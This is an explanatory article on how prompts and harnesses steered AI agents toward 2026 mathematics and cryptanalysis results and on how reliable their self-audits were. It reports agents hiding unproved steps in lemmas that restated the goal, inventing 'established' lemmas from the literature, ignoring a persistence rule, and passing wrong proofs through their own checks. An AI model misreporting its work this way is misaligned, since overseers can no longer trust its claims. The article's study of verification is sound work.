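The agents also had to return concrete results, such as lemmas, equations or counterexamples. OpenAI told the root agent to reject progress updates, expressions of hope, and assurances that an unproved "global compatibility statement" was a formality. The hard part of the eventual proof is a global compatibility problem, in which the choices at the two ends of every edge have to agree. OpenAI may have added the warning after seeing earlier runs fail there, but an expert could have written it without seeing any failed runs, because many approaches to the conjecture build a cover locally and then have to make the parts fit.

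Several instructions require persistence. The root agent must launch new rounds after the first wave fails, must not return merely because its agents report serious gaps, and must spend at least eight hours on the problem before it considers stopping. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that most of the prompt is there to make the model put in the effort the problem needs. As the calculation above shows, this persistence also makes the audit more important.

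Finally, OpenAI restricted web search to ordinary background and standard named theorems. The agents could not look for a solution to the conjecture or check whether it was still open. This removes another reason to stop and makes the result better evidence of what the model can do, since an agent that found a solution online would have shown only that it could search.

OpenAI's prompt does much to direct the search and organise the self-audit, but it leaves the mathematical steps almost entirely to the agents. It contains no decomposition of the proof. "Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models" had already observed that anyone who can decompose a problem has nearly solved it.

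### The eight-hour rule and the missing exit

The prompt is also a small test of whether agents follow long instructions, and the run did not meet its most easily checked requirement. OpenAI asked the agents to spend at least eight hours "before even thinking of returning or giving up", but they returned in less than one hour.

More charitably, the root agent may have taken the rule as a ban on giving up early, which no longer mattered once it had a proof. It may have added up the running time of all its agents, since 64 agents running for nearly an hour make about 60 hours. Or it may not have kept track of time at all. Commenters on Hacker News noted that a model can measure time only if the harness supplies timestamps or lets it run a clock command. OpenAI's documents don't show which of these happened.

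Stopping early did no harm, because experts and Lean could check the proof afterwards. In a field without a verifier, an early stop would be much harder to interpret. A consultant who asks for eight hours of market research and gets a report after one hour can't easily tell whether the agent finished quickly or stopped before the work was done.

The instructions contradict each other on what the root agent should do if it fails to find a complete proof. OpenAI told it to produce a complete proof if one survives the audit, and "otherwise report only the strongest rigorously proved derivation and its exact remaining gap". Later in the instructions, OpenAI told it to return only with a complete proof, and explicitly ruled out returning with a partial result or an isolated missing lemma.

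The conflict never came up because this run succeeded, but it could matter a lot in a failed run. An agent that followed the first rule would give a mathematician something useful and honest. An agent that followed the second could keep working until someone stopped it, or present a flawed proof as complete. The prompt doesn't make a flawed proof acceptable, but it leaves no permitted way to admit failure, and the only protection is an audit by the same model. Someone adapting the prompt for a business plan or a medical question would do better to keep the first rule and delete the second.

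Outsiders can check very little else. They can see that the agents returned a full proof rather than a partial one, but not whether the root agent kept a register, withheld the favoured approach, or marked anything as blocked. The prompt therefore records what OpenAI asked for and is only a rough guide to what the agents did.

### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

OpenAI used some of the same ideas on a much larger scale two months later. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and a famous open question was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force. A group of about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof in about 88 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved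 One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also reports the 10,000-agent run and notes the controversy around it.

The official problem comes in four versions. Two require a proof that flows stay smooth, and two require a proof that they can break down. This time OpenAI gave the two kinds to separate groups of agents, and the solution came from the side that assumed a breakdown. If every agent had been told to assume that flows stay smooth, much as the cycle double cover prompt assumed one answer, the run would have failed however well the agents worked.

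Within each side, OpenAI encouraged the groups to explore different approaches. It let them work separately for a while, then used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The successful group had received such guidance. The July prompt follows the same order, with groups working independently first and exchanging ideas later.

People did more to direct this run, however. OpenAI had also set its agents some easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems, gave them the Euler solution, and switched them to a newer version of the model when one became available. In July, OpenAI had left such decisions to the root agent in a single text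 written in advance, but in September people could revise the guidance based on what the agents had found.

The September run also ended with formal verification, when GPT-6 Astra spent a further 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it. The cycle double cover prompt does not mention Lean, and its agents could use only their own audits to decide when to stop. In both cases the decisive check came after the search and did not involve the written guidance.

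The Navier–Stokes result is not evidence of how much the guidance contributed either. OpenAI used an unreleased model that it described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and an enormous amount of computing. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text, across all the problems they tried. Willison calculated that this would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Because the model and the amount of computing also changed, nobody can attribute the result to the separate groups or to the later exchange of ideas.

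### Whether the heuristics were needed

GPT-5.6 solved the cycle double cover problem with this guidance, but OpenAI published no run without it, so it is unclear whether the guidance was necessary. OpenAI also didn't say how many times the agents had tried and failed, or how many earlier versions of the prompt it had used. Commenters on Hacker News asked for all of this. A prompt that worked on its first attempt would be impressive, but success with a fiftieth version might owe more to repetition, and readers can't tell from a single published proof which happened.

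Some commenters thought the heuristics helped. One argued that language models tend to pursue a single line of thought deeply, so a person has to supply the breadth. Another suggested that models don't search this widely by default because, for most tasks, a decent answer soon is worth more than an exhaustive search. On this view, a model trained on ordinary requests learns to stop early, and the prompt signals that this problem is unusual. This explanation is reasonable and fits Bloom's account of why people had missed the proof, but neither commenter had tested it.

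Others were struck by how much of the prompt was advice that a strong model ought to work out for itself. A case from the same summer gives this view some support. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes two teams that used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on a question in quantum cryptography. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, ran the model in two-hour stretches, checking its progress and redirecting it when necessary. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai used a custom system designed to help models propose and criticise solutions. Both teams obtained proofs of the same result and submitted their papers about three hours apart.

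The two teams steered the model in such different ways that the details of either method were probably not essential. But because both teams steered it, the case is little evidence of whether the model needed steering at all. The problem may also have been close to solved, since other researchers had published essentially the same construction earlier that year without proving that it was secure enough.

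Other work by OpenAI points towards less elaborate guidance. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that on First Proof, a set of research problems with unpublished answers, the company had moved from hurried attempts with human prompting to a simple prompting strategy. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. Almost all of them came from a single agent and a single prompt rather than a team of 64, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), though a single prompt can still be long.

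The October release also gives an idea of how often such attempts fail. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the number of problems tried at about 4,000. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 results as full solutions, so it fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those tried. The release included only ten of the prompts. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had published neither the prompts for an earlier group of ten proofs, each costing less than $2,000, nor the number of problems on which it had spent the same amount and failed.

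The October results came from an unreleased model, so they don't establish how much help GPT-5.6 needed in July. OpenAI's guide to a later family of models, *Using GPT-6.2*, still suggests telling the model to persist until the task is complete and to check its work before finishing. It offers short, general passages for common problems, but nothing like a register of approach families. The simpler parts of the July prompt may still be useful and newer models may not need the rest, but the guide doesn't report any comparison.

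A proper test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could run GPT-5.6 on the conjecture 20 times with the full prompt, 20 times with only the problem statement, and 20 times with the statement and the demand for persistence. A Hacker News commenter estimated that 64 agents working for an hour would cost between $275 and $485 at ordinary processing speeds. At the upper figure, 60 runs would cost about $29,000, though failed runs might last much longer. The researchers would need the July version of the model and would have to block web access, because the proof is now public and later models may have learned it in training.

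## How often wrong proofs passed the agents' own checks

Nobody has properly measured how often a wrong proof passes an agent's self-audit. Mathematics is a good field to look for evidence because experts or a proof checker can often determine afterwards whether an accepted proof was right. The evidence so far includes school competition problems from 2025, ten research problems from February 2026, and hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October 2026.

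### A loop of solving, criticising and repairing

In 2025, the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students, was still hard for language models. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a method that used only prompts to make commercial models check and revise their solutions repeatedly. The model wrote a solution, then reviewed and improved it. Under a different prompt, the same model listed the solution's errors in a report, which it could reread to remove false alarms. It then revised the solution and checked it again. Huang and Yang accepted a solution only if it passed the check five times, and rejected it if serious errors kept appearing.

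Under the checking prompt, the model acted as a strict olympiad grader whose only task was to find and report problems, not fix them. It had to check every step and classify each problem as a critical error or a justification gap. A critical error breaks the argument. An example is the claim that A > B and C > D imply A − C > B − D, which fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 0 because 5 − 3 is less than 4 − 0. After finding such an error, the model had to ignore everything that relied on it but still check any independent parts. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a full argument. The model assumed such a step was true and checked the rest, so one report could cover the whole solution.

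Huang and Yang also told the solver that a right answer with flawed reasoning counted as a failure. If it couldn't find a complete solution, it was to present only partial results it could prove. That is a clearer alternative to claiming a complete solution than OpenAI gave its agents in the cycle double cover prompt.

The loop solved five of the six problems from the 2025 competition with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. MathArena, an outside evaluator, had tested the same models without the loop, letting each one write 32 solutions per problem and choose its own best. In that test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 scored 21.4% and GPT-5 scored 38.1%. MathArena later ran the loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a competition for university students, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

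These scores are now out of date, since models have moved on from olympiad problems to famous open ones, but they show that a loop of prompts could greatly improve a model's work without any change to the model itself. How much of the improvement came from the criticism is less clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per query, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. Each later step gave it a new allowance, so some of the gain may have come from working longer.

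Huang and Yang had no figures on how reliable the checker was. From long use, it seemed to them that it seldom missed a critical error, and that running it a few more times would very likely catch one it had missed. If a single check misses an error 20% of the time and the checks are independent, five checks will all miss it only about once in 3,000 cases. But if the model misses the error because of a misconception, the checks aren't independent, and all five may miss it.

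### First Proof

First Proof was closer to research than olympiad problems are, since those have short solutions that experienced graders know well. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, 11 mathematicians set ten problems on 5 February 2026 and gave AI systems a week to solve them. The mathematicians could then judge the attempts against their own unpublished solutions.

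OpenAI tried all ten problems with a model it was still training, and posted the attempts on 14 February. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI judged that five of the attempts, on problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, had a high chance of being correct. Several others were still under review. OpenAI had initially believed its attempt at problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after the organisers published their commentary and others analysed the proof.

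OpenAI's staff steered the model as they went instead of relying on one long instruction. They sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful. After experts commented on some proofs, the staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. They also passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI later published an appendix of prompt patterns meant to simulate these exchanges, rather than the staff's actual messages.

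The wrong proof of problem 2 had therefore convinced people at OpenAI as well as a model. If the other five proofs are right, one of the six (17%) that OpenAI at some point considered likely correct was wrong. Six proofs are far too few to estimate an error rate, since the 95% confidence interval for one failure in six extends from below 1% to above 60%.

In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that all the models together solved about eight of the ten problems but also produced thousands of pages of garbage. The article explains that the wrong proofs are hard to spot because a model may cite a published theorem as if it were stronger than it is, or make the crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. A human checker who tires of the calculation will miss the mistake, and a model that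 treats the stronger version of the theorem as true will accept the citation.

One outside team tried to reduce this risk by having a model from a different family grade the proofs. In its solver prompt, the team told GPT-5.2 Pro that a documented failure was better than a fake proof. The model had to number its main steps, confirm that every theorem it cited applied, and mark any step that depended on an unproved claim. It then had to reread the argument as a sceptical referee would, testing small cases such as n = 1, 2 and 3. If problems remained, the team followed up with a one-line prompt asking the model to continue with the open parts.

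The grader's instructions were to give a score from 0 to 10 and to ignore anything the solver had written about its own success. A confident summary can sway a reader who hasn't yet found an error. The team also planned to translate its proofs into Lean.

The team reported seven attempts at the ten problems. Judged against the official answers, three were correct and one was partly correct. The solver was allowed to submit partial results, and the team may have presented the other three as such, so they were not necessarily false proofs that fooled the grader. Even with the careful wording and the second model family, the attempts were not reliable enough to use without the official answers.

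### The release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) describes as 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result used roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Most results came from one prompt to one agent, so any self-audit probably happened mostly within a single agent's run.

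Besides the full solutions, OpenAI counted 27% of the groups as solutions of special cases. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the groups, or about 156, came with a complete Lean proof. The other 216 or so relied at least partly on prose arguments. In its release notes, quoted in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

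Some wrong proofs passed the agents' own checks. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers on 7 October because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn no more papers, but another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

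A step-by-step audit ought to catch a wrong sign. Huang and Yang's checking prompt gave a simple miscalculation as an example of a critical error. But only ten of the prompts are public, so outsiders mostly can't tell whether OpenAI had asked the agents for such an audit.

The withdrawals also show how an error can spread when results depend on each other. The release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which were unconfirmed as of 10 October. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being right, there would be about an 86% chance that all three were right.

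Mathematicians had asked for more information a week before the release. An advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study surveyed the field and received over 600 replies. In its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group asks AI companies to publish, for every result, the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also asks them to formalise proofs as far as possible and to state how many problems of similar difficulty the model tried and failed to solve.

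OpenAI followed part of this advice. It reported the number of problems attempted and the average computing used, and published summaries of the model's reasoning for the ten results that came with prompts. It rejected the group's request to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. TechSpot quotes OpenAI's reply that continued evaluation helps it develop tools for mathematics and science faster.

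Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. The 372 results from 4,000 attempted problems amount to about 9%. For anyone who writes long instructions, the missing prompts matter more than the success rate. With the prompts for all 372 results and for the failures, researchers could at least have looked for a link between the instructions and the errors.

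### Why the withdrawals don't give an error rate

By 10 October, when readers had had four days with the papers, three of the 722 (0.4%) had been withdrawn. This figure counts only mistakes that somebody had found, so it isn't the rate at which self-audit fails. At one week per paper, one expert would need about 14 years to read all 722. The count will probably rise as more people read them, and errors in obscure papers may go unnoticed for a long time.

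The Lean proofs also make the overall rate too favorable to the self-audit. Lean rejects any proof broken by a sign error, so the withdrawals are better evidence about the 216 groups without complete Lean proofs than about the release as a whole. Some wrong proofs may also have failed during translation into Lean, before OpenAI published anything. Those would be failures of the self-audit too, but they aren't counted among the withdrawals.

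The 14 repairs are hard to classify. Huang and Yang would have rejected a proof with a serious gap even if its conclusion was true, while a mathematician might fill the gap in an afternoon and consider the result sound. Whether such a proof counts as a failure of the audit depends on whether the audit was meant to find false theorems or incomplete arguments.

The miss rate of an audit is the share of wrong proofs that it accepts. Calculating it requires knowing how many wrong proofs the model produced in all 4,000 attempts, including those that its checks rejected. Even a complete list of errors in the published papers would omit the rejected proofs. A reader could use it to calculate only the share of accepted proofs that are wrong, which depends heavily on how hard the problems are.

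Suppose a model writes 4,000 proofs, of which 400 are right, and its audit accepts every right proof and 1% of the wrong ones. The audit accepts 400 right proofs and 36 wrong ones, so about 8% of the accepted proofs are wrong. If the problems are harder and only 40 of the 4,000 proofs are right, an audit with the same error rates accepts 40 right proofs and about 40 wrong ones, so about half of the accepted proofs are wrong.

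This is a serious problem for self-audit in unfamiliar fields, where right answers are likely to be rare. A much larger share of the results that pass will be wrong on a hard task than on a routine one, but someone who has seen an audit work well on routine tasks may trust it just as much on a hard one.

A proper measurement would need the model's proofs after its own checks but before anyone else had filtered them. The advisory group asked for something close to this when it encouraged companies to release their models' first outputs. Experts or Lean could then check a random sample that included both accepted and rejected proofs.

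### Lean inside the loop

Another option is not to let the model decide whether to accept a proof. For its August 2026 release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI used Lean only after the model had found the arguments and people had worked with the model to write them up. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus uses Lean to check the work throughout. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes the system and its tests on several hundred open problems.

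The user supplies a Lean file that states the theorem, with the word "sorry" in place of the proof. Lean accepts "sorry" as a placeholder so that people can work on one part of a proof while leaving others unfinished. In the basic version of the system, several agents work on the file separately. Each uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to edit the proof, runs Lean after every turn, and uses any error messages to guide the next edit. If a session ends with gaps remaining, the agent adds a note on what it has learned and starts a new session from there. The run succeeds only if the file compiles without "sorry" and a separate program confirms that the agent did not improperly alter the theorem.

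In the full version, agents can send small gaps to AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system that specialises in Lean proofs. They also share a collection of unfinished proofs, which a cheaper model ranks by how plausible, clear and novel they seem. This ranking helps decide which attempts to continue, but it can't get a proof accepted.

DeepMind ran the full version on 353 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved nine. Two of the questions it answered had been open for 56 years. The computing cost a few hundred dollars per solved problem, excluding the cost of the 344 failures. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Its 2.5% success rate on the Erdős problems was lower than OpenAI's 9% in October, but the problems and models were different.

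The basic version then solved all nine of the solved problems. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder ones but cost about twice as much on the others. Because the team chose problems that the full version had already solved, the comparison can't show whether the basic version would have solved others. Basic agents running smaller models solved none of the nine. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute the basic version's success to better language models and to feedback from Lean.

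The researchers' analysis of failed runs is the most direct evidence here of what written instructions can't do. The agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the target theorem in slightly different words, and it continued after the researchers explicitly told it not to. OpenAI's cycle double cover prompt had relied on a similar instruction. In other failed runs, the agent presented unproved lemmas as established results from the literature. The researchers looked for these results and found that the agent had made them up.

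In a prose proof, either move could have looked like progress. A reader, or another copy of the same model, might accept a lemma because it has a plausible name and is said to be well known. In Lean, a lemma needs a formal proof however plausible or well known it is, so the word "sorry" stayed in the file and the run counted as a failure. The model made the same kinds of mistakes as other models, but the harness prevented it from reporting them as a proof.

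### What people still have to check

Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians meant, and a small mismatch can make a hard question easy or turn it into a different one.

This happened with two of the nine Erdős problems. Problem 125 starts from two sets of whole numbers, those whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether sums of a number from each set make up a positive share, or density, of all whole numbers. Natural density is the value that a set's share of the numbers up to N approaches as N grows. Some sets have no natural density because this share never settles. Lower density, roughly the lowest level to which the share keeps returning, always exists. The agent found a proof using natural density, which exposed the ambiguity in the word "density". People changed the statement to lower density,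 and the agent solved that version too, showing that the lower density is zero.

Another mismatch arose with a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The problem is to determine whether two families of functions are the same. The agent solved it for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved that it worked. Both proofs were valid, but only Green could say which version he had intended.

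For the Erdős problems, Tsoukalas and colleagues had experts compare the formal statement with the original only after the agent succeeded, so the experts read nine statements instead of 353. For the number sequences, another model had written the formal statements, so the agent first had to prove that each definition produced the sequence's first few terms. People then reviewed the results. The outside team in First Proof planned to have a model translate the Lean version back into ordinary language and compare it with the original problem. This is also self-audit, although errors are easier to spot in a short statement than in a long proof.

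Formal verification can save people a lot of checking. For OpenAI's ten results of August 2026, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a person checking the translation has to read 12 formal statements instead of 249 pages. OpenAI's files gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", so a human check was still useful. The same task was much bigger in October, and Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

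Some of those statements are easy to check. One of the October results, a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis that a full proof superseded in November, has a formal statement only nine lines long. It uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematics library, which leaves little room for a mismatch. AlphaProof Nexus succeeded mainly in areas such as combinatorics and number theory, where the library is well developed. In a newer field without such definitions, someone has to write them before an agent can use Lean at all, and an expert has to read each one to check that it has the intended meaning.

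## Two research runs steered with little written guidance

OpenAI gave its agents two pages of search rules for the cycle double cover conjecture, but people wrote far less in two research runs that Anthropic published in 2026. In one, researchers who were not cryptographers used a handful of short messages to push a model towards a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data. In the other, which took place earlier, nine agents looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, and each got only a vague hint about where to start. These agents could request a score at any time, but no program could check whether the AES attack was right.

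### A few short messages about AES

The US standards agency NIST adopted the AES cipher in 2001. The version with a 128-bit key encrypts data in ten rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to find out how much safety margin the full cipher has. A leading attack on seven rounds, from 2013, takes about 2⁹⁹ steps. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a model called Claude Mythos Preview made that attack 200 to 800 times faster.

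In the 2013 attack, the attacker guesses part of the key, uses the guess to undo the outer rounds, and looks up the result in an enormous table prepared beforehand. A match suggests that the guess is right. For each guess, the attacker also has to try all 256 values of one more byte. The model found a way to summarise the data, called a fingerprint, that is the same for every value of that byte, so the attacker no longer has to try them all. The attack is still impractical because the victim would have to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker.

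A researcher built a harness that let agents propose hypotheses and test them by experiment, then asked for an attack that beat the best known one. In the early runs, the model stopped searching and wrote that AES with five or six rounds was "just genuinely hard" and that it had found nothing because "there's nothing easy to find".

The researcher replied that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try", and that they need a good amount of prompting. The model responded by rewriting its own harness to instruct agents to search for new ideas. This produced some ideas that helped against six rounds, and the researcher then asked why the model wasn't trying seven.

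The researcher sent three more messages. A few hours later, the model was still looking for simple attacks, and the researcher told it to behave like a top researcher and find new ones. The next morning, the model proposed switching to a different cipher, and the researcher refused. That night, the researcher repeated that the goal was hard findings, not easy ones. Three days later, an agent found the central idea, which the model named the Möbius Bridge. Other agents refined it over the next few days. The run produced about a billion tokens and cost roughly $100,000.

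None of these messages contained any cryptography. They set the level of ambition and kept the target fixed. OpenAI's prompt did the same, among other things, by telling agents to assume that a proof existed. People also made the larger decisions. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) notes that the model did not choose to study AES or decide to publish anything.

The first message probably had an effect, because the model rewrote its harness directly afterward. The effect of the later messages is harder to judge, because Anthropic reports no comparable run without them, and by then the agents also had more time and a growing record of failed attempts to learn from.

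The model had certainly been too pessimistic. In *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) improved the same 2013 attack by using a related property of the same part of the cipher. Their paper reached a public archive the day after Anthropic's announcement, so these human cryptographers had presumably done most of the work before then. They were surprised that nobody had previously examined the property's usefulness for this kind of attack.

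### The long brief behind the short messages

The researcher typed only a few lines, but the agent that found the Möbius Bridge worked from a long brief inside the harness. Anthropic's *Mythos Preview's Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026) describes the brief in detail. The model rewrote that document for clarity before Anthropic published it, so the original wording may have been different. The model had also rewritten the harness, so it probably wrote much of the brief too.

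The brief gave the agent the role of "inventor" and asked for a new family of attacks on six-round AES. Other agents had already tried about 200 variants of known attacks, and none had beaten the published record. The brief therefore ruled out five known families as the main approach and suggested nine directions, such as studying how groups of transformations act on the cipher's internal state, or writing down what a proof of the cipher's security would need and finding the step where the proof fails.

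The brief also prescribed a working method. The agent had to choose one mathematical object, define how it changes in a single round, and measure it over one to six rounds. If a pattern survived, the agent had to test whether an outsider could observe it and whether it depended on the key. If nothing survived, the agent had to work out why before trying something else. Under OpenAI's prompt, a root agent had to keep many approaches going, whereas under this brief one agent had to stay with one idea until it fully understood that idea. The two rules are compatible because the AES harness ran many agents.

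The brief handled failure better than OpenAI's prompt, which gave contradictory rules for a run without a complete proof. The brief counted a new object as a success if it showed a pattern after four or more rounds, even if it led to no attack. The agent also had to name any published attack that beat its result. These rules let the agent honestly report a modest result despite the pressure to find something extraordinary.

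The final attack targets seven rounds instead of the six in the brief, and it belongs to the meet-in-the-middle family, one of the five that the brief had ruled out. Later agents had combined the new idea with the older method. The ban may have helped by forcing one agent to look for a new approach, but a ban on every agent for the whole run would have excluded the attack that Anthropic eventually published.

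Instructions written inside a harness can also be wrong. An earlier agent found an error in its brief, which gave 2⁶⁹ as the number of steps needed for a known type of attack on seven rounds. The correct figure was about 2¹²⁰. The agent could catch this error because it could calculate the figure itself. A wrong premise about a market or a patient might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

The harness could verify attacks that needed little enough computation to run. Agents could query a copy of the cipher that held a secret key and check whether a key they had recovered was correct. The harness allowed only 16 such checks per run, so that agents couldn't use them to search for the key. A complete attack on seven rounds needed far too much computation to be tested this way.

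### A week to find, a month to check

The improved attack would take more than 20 million years on a machine that performed a trillion encryptions a second, so *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* reports tests of its parts. Nasr and Carlini, the two Anthropic researchers who checked the work, are not experts in cryptography. The model found and developed the attack in about a week, but they needed nearly a month, and several hundred hours of work, to gain confidence in it and write it up.

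They ran the complete attack on a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key, and it recovered all eight keys they tried. Trying every key would have been much faster at that size, so this only tested whether the parts worked together. On real seven-round AES, they recovered 50 out of 50 keys by using two shortcuts unavailable to an attacker. They used the known key to pick out the rare pair of messages the attack depends on, and to build the one correct table entry instead of the whole table.

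With the second shortcut, wrong guesses might match some of the entries that the researchers hadn't built. To test for this, they took one key and tried all 2³² values of four of its bytes, and only the correct value matched. They also had a Lean proof that false matches are rare, but it assumes that wrong guesses behave like random data, and it covers a longer fingerprint than the one the attack stores. Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that they couldn't prove the property they needed, so the case for the attack rests on the measurements.

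The checks more than halved the estimated speedup over the published attack. Counting operations, the usual method, gave a speedup of about 840 times for the fastest version, while timing the main components on a real machine gave about 360 times.

Even this process was not fully independent of the model, because Nasr and Carlini designed the calculations but asked a language model to carry them out. Six outside cryptographers, including two who had devised the 2013 attack, commented on a draft. The evidence is much stronger than a self-audit, since a failed key recovery doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but a mistake in the test code could still have misled everyone. Nasr and Carlini thought they could have finished the paper ten times faster if a program had been able to check such attacks without running them.

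### HAWK, an attack that people could run

Anthropic's other result from the same work was much easier to check. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, and its designers had entered it in a NIST competition for schemes that can withstand quantum computers. HAWK hides a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and an attacker who works out the hidden arrangement can forge signatures. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown that knowing a certain kind of symmetry of the grid would make the arrangement far easier to work out, roughly halving HAWK's security in bits, and the model found a symmetry that worked.

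People gave little guidance here too. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this area, and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use. Finding, developing and testing the attack took about 60 hours and cost about another $100,000. The key idea came from a pair of agents. One rejected it too early as infeasible, but the other kept going and made it work. A single agent deciding which ideas to drop might have missed the attack.

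HAWK's designers had also published a small version, HAWK-256, as a target for attackers. The expected work to break it fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, which an ordinary server can do. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, puts the expected running time at 3 hours and 42 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores. The program then signs a message with the recovered key and checks the signature with NIST's reference code. If the check succeeds, it shows that the attack worked without anyone having to judge the reasoning behind it.

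Anthropic announced the attack on 28 July 2026. According to the security newsletter Qtonic Quantum (2026), an outside cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the announcement. Checking the attack took longer than these times suggest, because Anthropic had shared it with the designers in June. The larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to break, so judging the damage to them took mathematics as well as a running program. The designers confirmed the mathematics and concluded that repairing HAWK would make it uncompetitive.

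The HAWK result is weaker evidence than it first appears that agents can find a research direction on their own in an unfamiliar field, because the published literature had already supplied much of the direction that a long instruction might otherwise provide. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says that the earlier work lacked only one modest step. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, adds that finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step, and that a human reached similar results later that week.

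### Nine agents and a score

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels training examples for a stronger one. The aim is for the strong model to learn the task without copying the weak model's mistakes.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The weak teacher was a model with half a billion parameters, and the strong student had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. Each agent had its own workspace, a forum where all nine shared findings, and a server that scored its results.

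The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (M − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak teacher's accuracy, C is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and M is its accuracy after training with the tested method. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 75% recovers 15 of the 20 points between them, so its PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than the teacher.

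Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. In the example above, these scores correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% accuracy. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

This comparison favors the agents somewhat. They could submit as many attempts as they liked and keep the best, so some of the 0.97 may reflect luck or a close fit to one set of test questions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also tested the two best methods on new tasks. The top method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging code, where it about doubled the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

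### Assigned directions and prescribed workflows

Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools for looking inside the model or changing how much weight each training example received. The agents then decided for themselves what to try. The researchers also ran nine agents without assigned directions. These agents progressed more slowly and finished with a lower score, though it was still almost three times the human score.

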